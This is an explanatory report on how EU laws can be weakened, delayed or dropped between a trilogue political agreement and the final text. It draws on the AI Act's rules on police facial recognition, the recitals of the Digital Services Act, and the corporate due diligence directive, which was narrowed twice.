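# Veto points between political deal and final legal text in technology legislation

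## The steps between a political agreement and a law in force

In the European Union, a political agreement is the deal that negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU announce at the end of their talks on a proposed law. The Parliament represents EU citizens, and the Council represents the governments of the 27 member states. The announcement has no legal force. Officials often have to finish the text, both institutions must vote for it, and lawyers must check it in every official language. The published law may need further rules before companies can comply with it, and legislators may amend it before it applies. At any of these steps, someone can weaken, postpone or remove a provision. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, has passed through all these steps since December 2023.

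### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU legislation. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, which covers most policy areas, the Parliament and the Council must then approve an identical text, or the proposal fails. The treaties allow up to three rounds of examination, called readings. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that in the 2019–2024 term the two institutions adopted 86% of files at first reading and the rest early in the second.

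The European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020) distinguishes the main forms a law can take. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in all member states. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve but lets national authorities choose the form and methods, which adds a stage of national legislation in which the content can change again.

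Both forms contain binding articles and, in the preamble, recitals that give reasons and guide interpretation. Recitals can still matter a good deal in practice. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note to member states' ambassadors on the AI Act, gives an example. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under recital 60k of that draft, the summary should be comprehensive at a general level rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets, so a company that wanted to publish very little would rely on the recital.

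Legislators reach agreement early because they negotiate informally in trilogues, meetings between representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission on one proposed law. The treaties do not mention trilogues, yet Del Monte counts 973 of them in the 2019–2024 term. The rapporteur, a member of the Parliament, leads its team, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments, and the Commission is supposed to mediate. They work from a four-column document, with the three institutions' positions in the first three columns and compromise wording added to the fourth as it emerges. Officials and lawmakers' aides draft much of that wording in technical meetings, where they turn negotiated points into legal language.

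The resulting deal is provisional because the negotiators cannot bind the institutions that sent them. Council approval requires a qualified majority, which the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* defines as 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, and a blocking minority needs at least four states. Ministers cast the formal votes, but Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, settles most questions beforehand, and ministers normally approve the result without discussion.

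### Seven stages after the deal

Technical drafting comes first. Staff of the three institutions take the four-column document, with whatever the negotiators settled in the last hours, and produce a single compromise text. For the AI Act, Verdict reported that they scheduled 11 technical meetings, starting on 12 December 2023, four days after the deal. In January they brought the recitals into line with the articles. Disputes over the Act's wording arose during the technical drafting.

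The Council presidency then sends the compromise text for confirmation to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. If the ambassadors endorse it, Coreper's chair writes to the responsible parliamentary committee to promise that the Council will approve the text if the Parliament adopts it in exactly that form. The ambassadors may have little time to read it. The law firm Sidley's note *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) cites reports that member states received the AI Act text on 21 January 2024, and the presidency circulated it officially on 26 January. Coreper voted on 2 February. A Council official told Tech Monitor that two weeks was "exceptionally long" compared with earlier laws.

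After receiving that letter, the Parliament's responsible committee takes a single vote on the whole deal. The full Parliament (the plenary) then adopts it by a simple majority as its first-reading position. Members may table amendments, but any that passed would force the Parliament to renegotiate with the Council. Ministers in the Council complete the adoption by approving the same text.

In legal-linguistic review, lawyer-linguists in the Parliament and the Council turn the compromise text into legally consistent versions in all official languages. According to the European Parliament's handbook, this usually takes eight weeks from Coreper's letter and ends before the plenary vote, since in principle nobody changes the text after that vote. The AI Act did not follow that order. Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reported that members would vote on a provisional version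 that the lawyer-linguists had not yet corrected, and the Parliament made the corrections in April through a corrigendum, a formal correction of an adopted text. Once both institutions have adopted a law, they sign it and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal.

The Commission writes secondary rules to fill in what the law leaves open, using powers that the law grants it. These rules take one of two forms. A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of the law, and the Parliament or the Council can block it. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law. A committee of member states usually votes on it, and the Parliament has no veto. The choice of form therefore decides who controls the detail. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model initially counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations of computation.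 The Commission must keep that threshold up to date, and the negotiators' lawyers concluded that it could do so only by delegated act.

Codes and standards turn general duties into instructions that a company can follow. The Commission asks European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and a company that follows the finished standard is presumed to comply with the law. For general-purpose models, the AI Act also provides for codes of practice. Industry develops them with member states participating, and the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, facilitates the work and assesses the codes. If a code proves inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules through an implementing act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments* puts the deadline for the codes at nine months after the Act's entry into force, three months before the duties they describe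 began to apply.

EU laws often apply in stages, months or years after publication, so legislators can amend them before they apply. The Commission proposes a second law that changes the first, and the Parliament and the Council put it through the same procedure, including trilogues. The amending act can change both dates and obligations. Legislators can pass it before the secondary rules or standards are ready, and can cite missing standards as a reason for postponement.

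The main dates for the AI Act come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The Council dates the deal to 9 December 2023, the day of its press release, although the talks ended late on 8 December.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators | Political agreement after the fifth trilogue |
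| 2 February 2024 | Coreper | Endorsement of the compromise text |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament's plenary | Adoption by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| April 2024 | Parliament | Approval of the corrected text |
| 21 May 2024 | Council | Formal adoption |
| 12 July 2024 | Official Journal | Publication, with entry into force on 1 August |
| 2 February 2025 | – | Prohibitions start to apply |
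| 2 August 2025 | – | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | – | Original start date for most other rules |

Before that last date arrived, the legislators changed it for high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. They reached a new deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The start date moved to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

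### Veto points and veto players

The political scientist Ellen Immergut popularized the term "veto point" in 1990 with *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, which compared health insurance politics in Sweden, France and Switzerland. She treated lawmaking as a series of decisions and looked for those at which opponents could stop a law. She argued that the position of these veto points explained the influence of doctors' associations better than the associations' strength did. For EU law, a fitting definition of a veto point is a stage at which an actor can block a provision or demand a change in exchange for letting it pass.

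George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The Parliament and the Council are veto players under the ordinary legislative procedure. A standards committee is not, because the AI Act remains law even if the committee never delivers a standard. But the committee does sit at a veto point, since a late or vague standard can make an obligation hard to apply.

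Until a law is published, its opponents win if nothing happens. After publication, it stands unless the Parliament and the Council both agree to amend it, so opponents have to build a majority in each. The exception is an obligation that cannot work without a secondary rule, because its opponents still win if that rule is never adopted.

Legislation is rarely blocked outright after a deal. Del Monte quotes the EU court's finding that the co-legislators adopt trilogue agreements "mostly without substantial amendment". She also cites research by Edoardo Bressanelli and colleagues into the reasons. Negotiating teams usually start with strong mandates, and if Parliament rejected its own negotiators' deal, it would find later deals with the Council harder to reach. The confirming votes also cover the whole package, so a government that dislikes one article would have to reject everything, including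 the parts it fought for.

Dilution, which leaves a provision in place but makes it narrower, later, optional or harder to enforce, is much easier than rejection. An official can dilute a provision by adding a qualifying phrase to a recital, and a company can press for dilution during the drafting of a code, without anyone having to vote against the law. This is good reason to expect dilution more often than rejection, but it is an argument from incentives. Researchers can count rejections because they leave a recorded vote, but many dilutions leave no such trace. The court's finding does not help much either, because it concerns changes to an existing text, and some important losses may occur while staff are still drafting.

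### Kept, diluted, delayed, dropped

A provision that negotiators announce may be kept or diluted in the final text, among other outcomes. It is kept if the final rule has the same scope and force as the deal. For example, the AI Act's highest fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, appears both in the December 2023 announcements and in the text that went to Coreper in January 2024. A provision is diluted if it survives in a weaker form, for instance if it covers fewer companies or offers a voluntary option instead of imposing a duty.

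Delay is strictly a kind of dilution, but it deserves its own category because a postponed obligation may still take effect in full. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, for example, were delayed by 16 months. A provision is dropped when legislators delete it, or when the act it depends on is never adopted. The AI Act's 2026 amendment almost dropped a duty to register certain systems whose providers consider them exempt from the high-risk category, but the Parliament and the Council reinstated it in their deal.

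The categories depend on the date of the judgement. In 2025 an observer would have called the high-risk rules kept.

### The baseline problem

Showing that a provision lost something after the deal requires knowing what the deal was, and for weeks outsiders did not know this for the AI Act. On 12 December 2023 the law firm Osborne Clarke (2023) wrote that the agreed text was not available and did not yet exist in final form. Reuters' *What's next for the EU AI Act?* reported the same week that the only public disclosure was a press release with broad points of agreement. Officials had received an email with more detail.

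The public first saw the wording of the AI Act through leaks on 22 January 2024. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reported that the journalist Luca Bertuzzi posted the 892-page four-column document and that the parliamentary adviser Laura Caroli then shared a 258-page consolidated version. The Council added the compromise text to its December press release only on 2 February, eight weeks after the deal and on the day Coreper voted.

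The AI Act's rule on fundamental rights impact assessments shows how hard it can be to tell whether drafters changed a deal after it was announced. In its December press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the Council of the EU announced that deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. In January the presidency described the obligation to the ambassadors as a "light version" for "some deployers": public bodies, private firms providing public services, and banks and insurers using certain systems. Perhaps the drafters narrowed the rule between the two dates, or perhaps the negotiators had already agreed the narrow rule in December and the press office described it loosely. The presidency said the light version followed the Council's revised mandate, which the ambassadors had granted before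 the final trilogue. This favours the second explanation but does not settle the matter, because a mandate records only what one side wanted.

Rights of access to documents help in part. In 2018 the EU's court ruled that the institutions must assess requests for documents from ongoing trilogues case by case and duly justify any refusal. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, had already proposed that the institutions release the four-column document and the agreed text as soon as possible after a file closes. Del Monte reports that the documents remain scattered across databases, and that a later Ombudsman inquiry found the Council and the Commission applying the exceptions to access too broadly. Even a complete set would have gaps where negotiators settled a point aloud and staff wrote the text afterwards. Claims that the AI Act lost something before late January 2024 therefore depend on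 press releases and participants' accounts, but anyone can check claims about later losses by comparing two texts.

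## Technical drafting after the political agreement

Officials start drafting an EU law's final wording long before the political agreement. When negotiators met for the AI Act's final trilogue on 6 December 2023, staff of the three institutions had already prepared most of the articles for approval. The negotiators spent three days on the remaining points, then left the staff to write down what they had agreed. One of those points was police use of facial recognition on recorded footage, where the written rule was weaker than the one the Parliament had announced.

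### How officials mark and settle the text

The four-column document has a numbered row for each paragraph or point of the law. In *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), a note to member states' ambassadors dated 24 November, the Spanish presidency explained how officials had marked the AI Act's rows. Green rows had wording that negotiators only needed to confirm, and red rows needed a political decision. Some articles stayed yellow, or kept words in brackets, until officials had made final checks. A fifth column held the presidency's compromise proposals. In late November, 12 topics still needed a political decision, including the list of prohibited uses and the exceptions for police.

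Officials had held six technical meetings in the month before that note. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and Council negotiators hold more technical meetings* (2023) listed dates up to 4 December, two days before the trilogue. The presidency also warned the ambassadors that drafting would continue after the trilogue, because officials would update some red rows only once the politicians had settled the larger questions.

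The 11 meetings scheduled from 12 December covered substance as well as style. Mukherjee and Foo wrote for Reuters that officials and lawmakers' aides would work out details of the law's scope and clarify the legal basis for governments' use of biometric surveillance. The ambassadors approved no text in this period. When they met on 15 December, they only heard a presidency debriefing on the AI Act, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024). *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, reported that France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse the deal before the holidays because they had not seen the final text.

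The Council presidency holds the draft during these weeks. Spain produced a full legal text on 22 December, nine days before its presidency ended. Belgium took over on 1 January, ran more technical meetings and finished the recitals. This is an advantage because the presidency chooses the first wording of each provision. Anyone who disagrees has to find the passage in a text of more than 250 pages and persuade the others to reopen it.

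### Choices that a drafter can make

Officials can turn the same one-line deal into a strong or weak rule, depending largely on how they word its scope. Negotiators of the EU's AI Act agreed to ban some predictive policing, the use of AI to predict who will commit a crime. In the text the Council of the EU circulated in January 2024, the ban covers systems that make such predictions "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits, but not systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. A police force that combines profiling with other evidence can argue that the word "solely" puts its system outside the ban.

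An exception in an EU law can let member states decide whether a rule applies to their own authorities. *The Member States' Wish List*, by the journalist Maximilian Henning, reproduces a text that the Council tabled during the final trilogue. One provision requires two qualified people to confirm a biometric system's identification before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats this double check as disproportionate. A member state can therefore exempt its own police by passing a law.

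The drafters also have to specify who can authorise exceptions to a rule. The AI Act lets authorities approve a high-risk system in exceptional cases before it has passed a conformity assessment. The Parliament wanted a judge to authorise such exemptions when they were made for public security. In November, the Spanish presidency told the ambassadors that the Council could not accept this, and proposed restoring three paragraphs that gave the Commission control over the process. The January text gives the Commission that control and does not require a judge's authorisation.

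Finally, drafters choose whether a sentence goes into an article or a recital. In the Council's trilogue text, one bracketed note asks for a recital with examples of the crimes that a provision on biometric categorisation would cover. Another suggests that the Commission's power to take legal action against a member state that breaks the rules "can be rather clarified in a recital". Recitals are not binding, so someone who wants a limit written down but not enforceable has good reason to prefer one.

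### Facial recognition on recorded footage

Police can run facial recognition on a live camera feed, or later on stored video. The AI Act bans police from using live identification in public places, with exceptions, and puts weaker limits on identification from stored video, which it calls "post-remote". The boundary matters because officers could wait a few minutes and call a search retrospective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that under recital 17 a system is live if it identifies people without significant delay, and that a minor artificial delay does not exempt it from the ban.

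Pingen (2023) reported in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that the Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban biometric identification in stored video, except where police were prosecuting serious crimes and had judicial authorisation. In November, the Council's Spanish presidency proposed dropping the ban and listing such systems as high-risk. In the text that Henning published, the Council added one duty, to notify two supervisory authorities when deploying such a system.

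Negotiators settled the safeguards for police use of biometric identification on the last day, 8 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described them as exhausted and still working on the safeguards that day. That night the European Parliament announced that police could use facial recognition on recorded footage only in a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The announcement also mentioned prior judicial authorisation and "strictly defined lists of crime" as conditions for biometric identification in public spaces generally, but did not make clear whether they applied to recorded footage or only to live identification.

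Other early accounts repeated the limit to serious crime but disagreed about the rest. *EU AI Act* (2023), published the next day by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, noted that nobody had yet defined "serious". SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights organisation, wrote that under the provisional terms police needed either prior judicial authorisation or a strictly necessary search for someone linked to a serious offence. Bodoky (2024) pointed out in *EU* that the Council had left the limit out of its own announcement.

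Outsiders learned about the Presidency's draft through leaks and press reports. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* relayed Politico's report that the changes were already in the Council's full legal text of 22 December. On 17 January, Bodoky described a leaked Presidency draft. His description matches Article 29(6a) of the text the Belgian presidency sent to ambassadors on 26 January, so the middle column below uses that wording. The last column uses the adopted provision as copied in myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10*.

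| | Reported on 8 December 2023 | Council draft | Final Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of offence | Serious crime, undefined | Any criminal offence | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises | A court, if the general statement covered recorded footage | A court, or an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review | Same as the draft |
| Time limit | Before use, on the same assumption | Request before use, or without undue delay and within 48 hours | Same as the draft |
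| Exceptions to authorisation | None in the Parliament's account | First identification of a potential suspect from "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the offence | Same as the draft |

Between the January draft and the adopted law, the first paragraph of the rule changed only in style. "Prior" became "ex ante", "convicted or suspected" became "suspected or convicted", and the final version refers to a "high-risk AI system", a label the Act already gave to these tools. If the negotiators' deal was altered, that happened before the ambassadors received their text.

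The loss of the word "serious" has the clearest effect. Drafters could have defined it simply by cross-referring to the list that the Council's trilogue text already used for live identification, which covered 19 kinds of offence that also had to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer argued in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that, without any threshold, a city could use facial recognition to remove homeless people for trespassing. Bodoky reports that Ella Jakubowska of EDRi had a related worry about acts that are crimes in only some countries, such as abortion in Poland.

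The time limit for searching recorded footage also constrains police less than it may appear to. For live identification, the Council's trilogue text let police start without authorisation only in a "duly justified situation of urgency", and then gave them 48 hours to request it. The rule on recorded footage has the same 48-hour limit but no urgency condition, so police can routinely search before requesting authorisation. As worded, the deadline applies to the request but not to the authority's answer. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it.

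The exception for a first identification probably matters most in daily police work. Detectives often search footage because they do not know who is in it, and they may not need authorisation for such searches. They need facts linked to a particular offence, but they judge for themselves whether they have them. Bodoky concluded that investigators could in practice use the technology at their own discretion.

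The final rule is stricter than the one the Council proposed. The January text added the authorisation requirement and a ban on untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person. Police must record each use in the case file, and authorities must report on their use every year. Police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. Member states may pass stricter laws.

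Some further limits ended up only in the preamble. According to *Recital 95*, as reproduced by DATUREX, police should search only a closed set of legally acquired footage and limit the search by place and time. A defendant could cite the recital to help interpret the article's requirement that each use be "strictly necessary", but not as a separate rule.

### The dispute over whether the deal changed

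Svenja Hahn, a German MEP who followed the AI Act for the liberal Renew group, objected in Table.Media's *AI Act* (12 January 2024) that the Spanish presidency's text no longer matched the result of the trilogue. Biometric Update reported that she called the text an "attack on civil rights" that would let police use retrospective facial recognition without court approval. Breyer objected more narrowly that the rule fell short of the Parliament's own press release.

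In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, the campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face said that so-called technical discussions had "gutted" one of the few biometric safeguards to survive the negotiations, although Spanish representatives had promised that nothing substantive would change after 8 December. It described the safeguard as a limit covering "serious cross-border crimes", a narrower class than the Parliament had announced. According to the coalition, member states forced the Parliament to agree to delete this limit, with France reportedly leading the push ahead of the Paris Olympics.

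The Council presidency gave a different account in its January note to the ambassadors. It wrote that the negotiators had agreed on "all political issues" in the trilogue and that the technical work in January only brought the recitals into line with the articles. The presidency explained the safeguards for recorded footage at some length but did not mention a limit to serious crime or the December meetings, where officials were due to discuss biometric surveillance and after which the full draft appeared. Its description of January may therefore be accurate without answering Hahn's complaint.

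The same applies to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, a report from the day of the ambassadors' vote. It cites an unnamed source who said there had been few last-minute changes to the text, but the disputed wording was already six weeks old by then.

The limit to serious crime was probably part of the deal. The Parliament announced it within hours, and EDRi and Henning also reported it, although all of them may have relied on the same negotiators. The Council's announcement did not mention the limit, which could mean that governments had never accepted it or already hoped to remove it. The coalition's account implies that the Parliament's representatives consented to the deletion. If so, the supposedly technical meetings reopened the negotiation, and only a few insiders could see what the Parliament was giving up.

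The evidence is thinner for the other three changes in the table. The Parliament's announcement is ambiguous about whether a court had to approve searches of recorded footage, and SHARE Foundation's summary implies that some searches needed no approval. The drafters may have weakened those conditions, or they may have written down agreed terms that the announcement left unclear.

### The recitals of the Digital Services Act

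Eighteen months earlier the Parliament had reacted differently to a similar problem with the Digital Services Act, the EU's regulation on how online platforms deal with illegal content. The Council, under the French presidency, and the Parliament reached a provisional agreement on the act on 23 April 2022, and officials then began to finalise the text.

According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act (DSA) caught in a fight*, the French presidency added a "stay-down" obligation to the preamble, which would have required platforms to make sure that illegal content did not reappear after they removed it. This is a much heavier duty than removing a post when someone reports it, since a platform may have to scan new uploads to find copies. Another disputed change would have protected some gambling websites and posts from removal. Digital Watch attributed the changes to the French presidency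 or other representatives, so France may not have written both.

A court deciding how quickly or thoroughly a platform must act could have used a recital about stay-down to interpret the articles. France would then have gained part of an obligation the negotiators had not put into the law.

Five of the Parliament's seven political groups complained that nobody had agreed to the changes: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Renew, the Greens, the Left and the conservative ECR. Parliament officials warned of a rift with the Council. Table.Media's *DSA* (2022) reported on 13 June that the dispute had lasted weeks and was reaching a critical point, because large parts of the Parliament found some of the French wording unacceptable.

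Three days later the responsible committee approved the agreement by 36 votes to 5, with one abstention, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve interinstitutional agreement on DSA*. The wide margin suggests that the groups had obtained a text they could accept. The published regulation contains no general duty to keep removed content down. Its Article 8 forbids any general obligation on platforms to monitor what they store, and recital 30 rules out reading the regulation as imposing a general duty to take proactive measures against illegal content. The vote and the final wording are consistent with a French retreat on stay-down, but they do not show how the two sides settled the gambling change.

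### Why the objections ended differently

The Parliament had less time in the AI Act case. Its elections were due in June 2024, and Bird & Bird expected officials to need a final draft by early February for both institutions to adopt the law before then. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* warned in December that missing the window would delay the law by at least another year and restart talks with a new Parliament and a Hungarian presidency. That prospect put pressure on MEPs who wanted an AI law but disliked one paragraph of it. In 2022 the next elections were two years away, and the French presidency had the more pressing deadline because its term ended on 30 June.

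The changes also differed in how easy they were to spot. The French presidency had added a recital, and a lawmaker who read it could ask when anyone had agreed to it. In the AI Act a limit disappeared, and the only public record of that limit was a press release. Hahn still noticed and objected three weeks before the ambassadors voted, so the difficulty of spotting the change does not fully explain why it survived, though it probably made her case harder to prove to colleagues.

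Divisions inside the Parliament look more important. On the Digital Services Act, groups from the Left to the ECR took the same side and could credibly threaten to withhold a majority, but biometric surveillance had split them. Agence Europe reported in June 2023 that the issue had distanced the EPP from Renew, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left, and that the full Parliament had rejected EPP amendments favouring police use against serious crime and terrorism. The groups that had won that vote also split in the trilogue. Henning, citing Euractiv, wrote that the liberal co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache, a member of Hahn's group, and Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats, seemed to have supported the Council's demands at least temporarily. Brando Benifei, the Social Democrat co-rapporteur, opposed them.

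The governments' interests may explain as much as the Parliament's divisions. The Spanish presidency had told the ambassadors in November that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on the prohibitions, which included police use of biometric identification. Governments would probably have fought harder over their own police powers than over a recital about online platforms, even against a united Parliament. There are only two cases, and in each of them time pressure, visibility, unity and the Council's resolve all favoured the same outcome, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed.

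## The confirming votes in the Council and the Parliament

Until the finished text reaches the ambassadors in Coreper, a government that dislikes the deal can only argue about wording, as governments did over facial recognition in the AI Act. There, it can withhold support from the whole law. Governments seldom do this, but between December 2023 and March 2024 they withheld support from several agreed laws, including the corporate sustainability due diligence directive, which was then narrowed to cover about two thirds fewer companies.

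### Why an abstention works as a no

When the Council votes by qualified majority, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote, because adoption requires the support of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, regardless of how many states vote. Where the treaties require unanimity, abstentions do not prevent the Council from adopting an act, under Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (European Union, 2016).

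Governments can stop a law in two ways. Thirteen of them can withhold support, which leaves at most 14 in favour. A smaller group can form a blocking minority if it has at least four members and represents more than 35% of the EU's population.

The Council updates the population figures every year. The shares below come from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) for 2023, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) for 2024 and *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) for 2026.

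| Share of EU population | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 18.72% | 18.47% |
| France | 15.16% | 15.11% | 15.18% |
| Italy | 13.32% | 13.25% | 13.19% |
| Together | 47.07% | 47.08% | 46.84% |

The three largest countries together have far more than 35% of the population, but they cannot block a law on their own because a block needs at least four countries. If all three had abstained in 2024 and everyone else had voted in favour, the law would have passed with the support of countries representing about 53% of the population. A fourth abstention would have blocked it, even from Malta, which has 0.12%. Germany and France had 33.83% between them, so they needed two partners with a combined share of a little over 1.17%.

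When coalition partners disagree about a law, their country's ambassador may have no instruction to vote either way and therefore abstain, which has the same effect as a vote against it.

Presidencies try to avoid votes they would lose. *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, a study of Council negotiations, found that negotiators mainly want to know whether a blocking minority exists, and that the presidency times adoption accordingly. Ministers who did not get what they wanted tend to join the majority once they know the measure will pass. Minutes therefore record few abstentions or votes against, and a postponed vote is often better evidence of opposition than a recorded vote against.

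Most deals pass without trouble. In a typical case recorded in mid-2026, Coreper "analysed and confirmed agreement on the final compromise text" of the Critical Medicines Act and authorised its chair to write to the Parliament (Council of the EU, 2026). Austria, Bulgaria and Malta attached statements, which let governments record their views without delaying the law.

### The failed vote on corporate due diligence

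The due diligence directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their business partners, and to prevent or end what they find. The Commission proposed it in February 2022, and negotiators reached a deal on 14 December 2023.

The Council of the EU's *Corporate sustainability due diligence* (2023) announced that the directive would cover companies with more than 500 employees and a worldwide turnover above €150 million. The European Parliament's *Corporate due diligence rules agreed to safeguard human rights and environment* also listed companies with more than 250 employees and €40 million in turnover, if they earned at least €20 million in a sector such as textiles, farming, mining or construction. Victims could claim damages, and companies had to adopt a plan to make their business compatible with limiting global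 warming to 1.5°C. Each member state had to set its maximum fine at 5% of turnover or more.

According to *CSDDD suffers horse-trading wars to finally get EU Member States' vote* (2024), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, Germany reversed its position in January and firmly opposed the law, which gave France and Italy an opening to ask for their own changes. The law firm Shearman (2024) reports that Germany and several other states announced they would abstain, and that the vote was taken off the agenda on 9 February and again on 14 February.

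Belgium, which held the presidency, finally put the text to the ambassadors on 28 February. One state opposed it, 13 abstained and 13 voted in favour, two short of the 15 required regardless of population. If the Council had counted only the votes cast, the directive would have passed by 13 to 1.

A diplomat told Agence Europe that the abstaining governments cited legal uncertainty, the administrative burden and the fear of a disadvantage on world markets (Marchal, *Member States reject provisional agreement on corporate due diligence*). Several, including France, questioned which companies the directive should cover. Governments had been negotiating over these matters since 2022, so it seems unlikely that they were reacting to something they had discovered in the final text. Lara Wolters, the Dutch Social Democrat who led the Parliament's negotiators, called the rejection "purely ideological".

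### What the Belgian presidency gave up to find a majority

Belgium circulated a compromise on 6 March that raised the threshold to 1,000 employees and €300 million in turnover. Germany said it would still abstain, and the presidency postponed the vote planned for 8 March. A second compromise, on 13 March, raised the turnover threshold to €450 million. The ambassadors approved it two days later.

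Germany abstained that day too, according to a Linklaters lawyer quoted in *European Council adopts watered down CSDDD*, so the concessions won over other governments. With Germany abstaining, opponents needed at least three more states with over 16.28% of the EU population to form a blocking minority. France and Italy together had 28.36%. If only Italy had joined Germany, the two would have had 31.97%, and a couple of small or medium-sized states could have supplied the rest. The presidency therefore had good reason to satisfy both France and Italy.

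Estimates of how many companies the approved text covers are fairly close. Global Witness, a campaign group that wanted a stronger law, counted about 16,300 companies under the December deal, 6,838 under the previous week's text and 5,400 under the approved text. Linklaters cited an estimate of about 5,500, almost 70% fewer than in December. Most of the reduction came with the first compromise, which Germany still rejected. The presidency did not restore those companies when Germany kept abstaining.

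Linklaters described several other changes, from reports of a text that was not yet public:

- The separate rules for smaller companies in high-risk sectors disappeared, although a review clause allowed the EU to return to the idea.
- The duties focused more on direct business partners than on indirect ones.
- Large companies no longer had to promote their climate plans, for example through financial incentives.
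- Member states gained more freedom over when victims could authorise organisations such as NGOs to sue for them.

The new text also delayed the law for most companies. Those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover would have to comply three years after the directive entered into force. Those with more than 3,000 employees and €900 million in turnover would have to comply after four years, and the rest after five.

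### The Parliament's choice

The Parliament had to decide whether to accept a deal that its own negotiators had not made. Shearman thought approval was no longer certain, given the extent of the changes. Wolters backed the text, although the magazine Renewable Matter quotes her calling the governments' behaviour "reprehensible and detrimental to the credibility of EU decision-making". It also quotes her celebrating the result because "people and the planet prevailed over cynicism". The Parliament approved the text on 24 April 2024 and the Council formally adopted it on 24 May, according to Chapman (2024) in *Agreement on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (update)*.

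The calendar and the voting rules both favoured acceptance. The April session was the last before the June elections, so a refusal would have passed the file to a new Parliament whose majority nobody could predict. Waiting for the Council to adopt its own position would not have helped much either, because the Parliament would then have needed an absolute majority of its members to amend or reject it. According to the European Parliament's activity report for the 2019–2024 term, *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, any majority required at least three political groups, which put pressure on negotiating teams to conclude early.

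A government that reopens a deal late in a term can therefore expect the Parliament to accept the changes if the law is still recognisable. The Parliament could have tested this expectation by rejecting the March text in April 2024, but its members evidently preferred not to.

### The second round of cuts, 2025–2026

On 26 February 2025, before any company had to comply with the weakened directive, the Commission proposed to cut it again. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2025, and the ambassadors approved it the next day, whereas approval of the 2023 deal had taken three months. According to the Belgian law firm Eubelius, the Parliament voted on 16 December and the Council on 24 February 2026.

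The resulting Directive (EU) 2026/470 (2026) limits the duties to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and moves the start date for all of them to 26 July 2029. In March 2024, the same thresholds had defined the first group of companies to comply. The directive exempts smaller companies, which had won a delay in 2024.

| | Deal of December 2023 | Law adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
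|---|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 500 employees and €150 million turnover | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €150 million turnover in the EU | Over €450 million | Over €1.5 billion |
| Smaller companies in high-risk sectors | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Climate plan | Required, with financial incentives for managers of larger companies | Required, without the incentives | No longer required |
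| Victims' claims for damages | EU-wide liability rule | EU-wide rule with more national discretion | National law decides on liability |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of turnover | At least 5% of turnover | 3% of turnover |

The amending directive gives the burden on companies as the main reason for the cuts. Its preamble quotes a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". It also argues that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on checking them. That argument supports a high threshold but does not explain why victims should lose an EU-wide right to sue the companies still covered.

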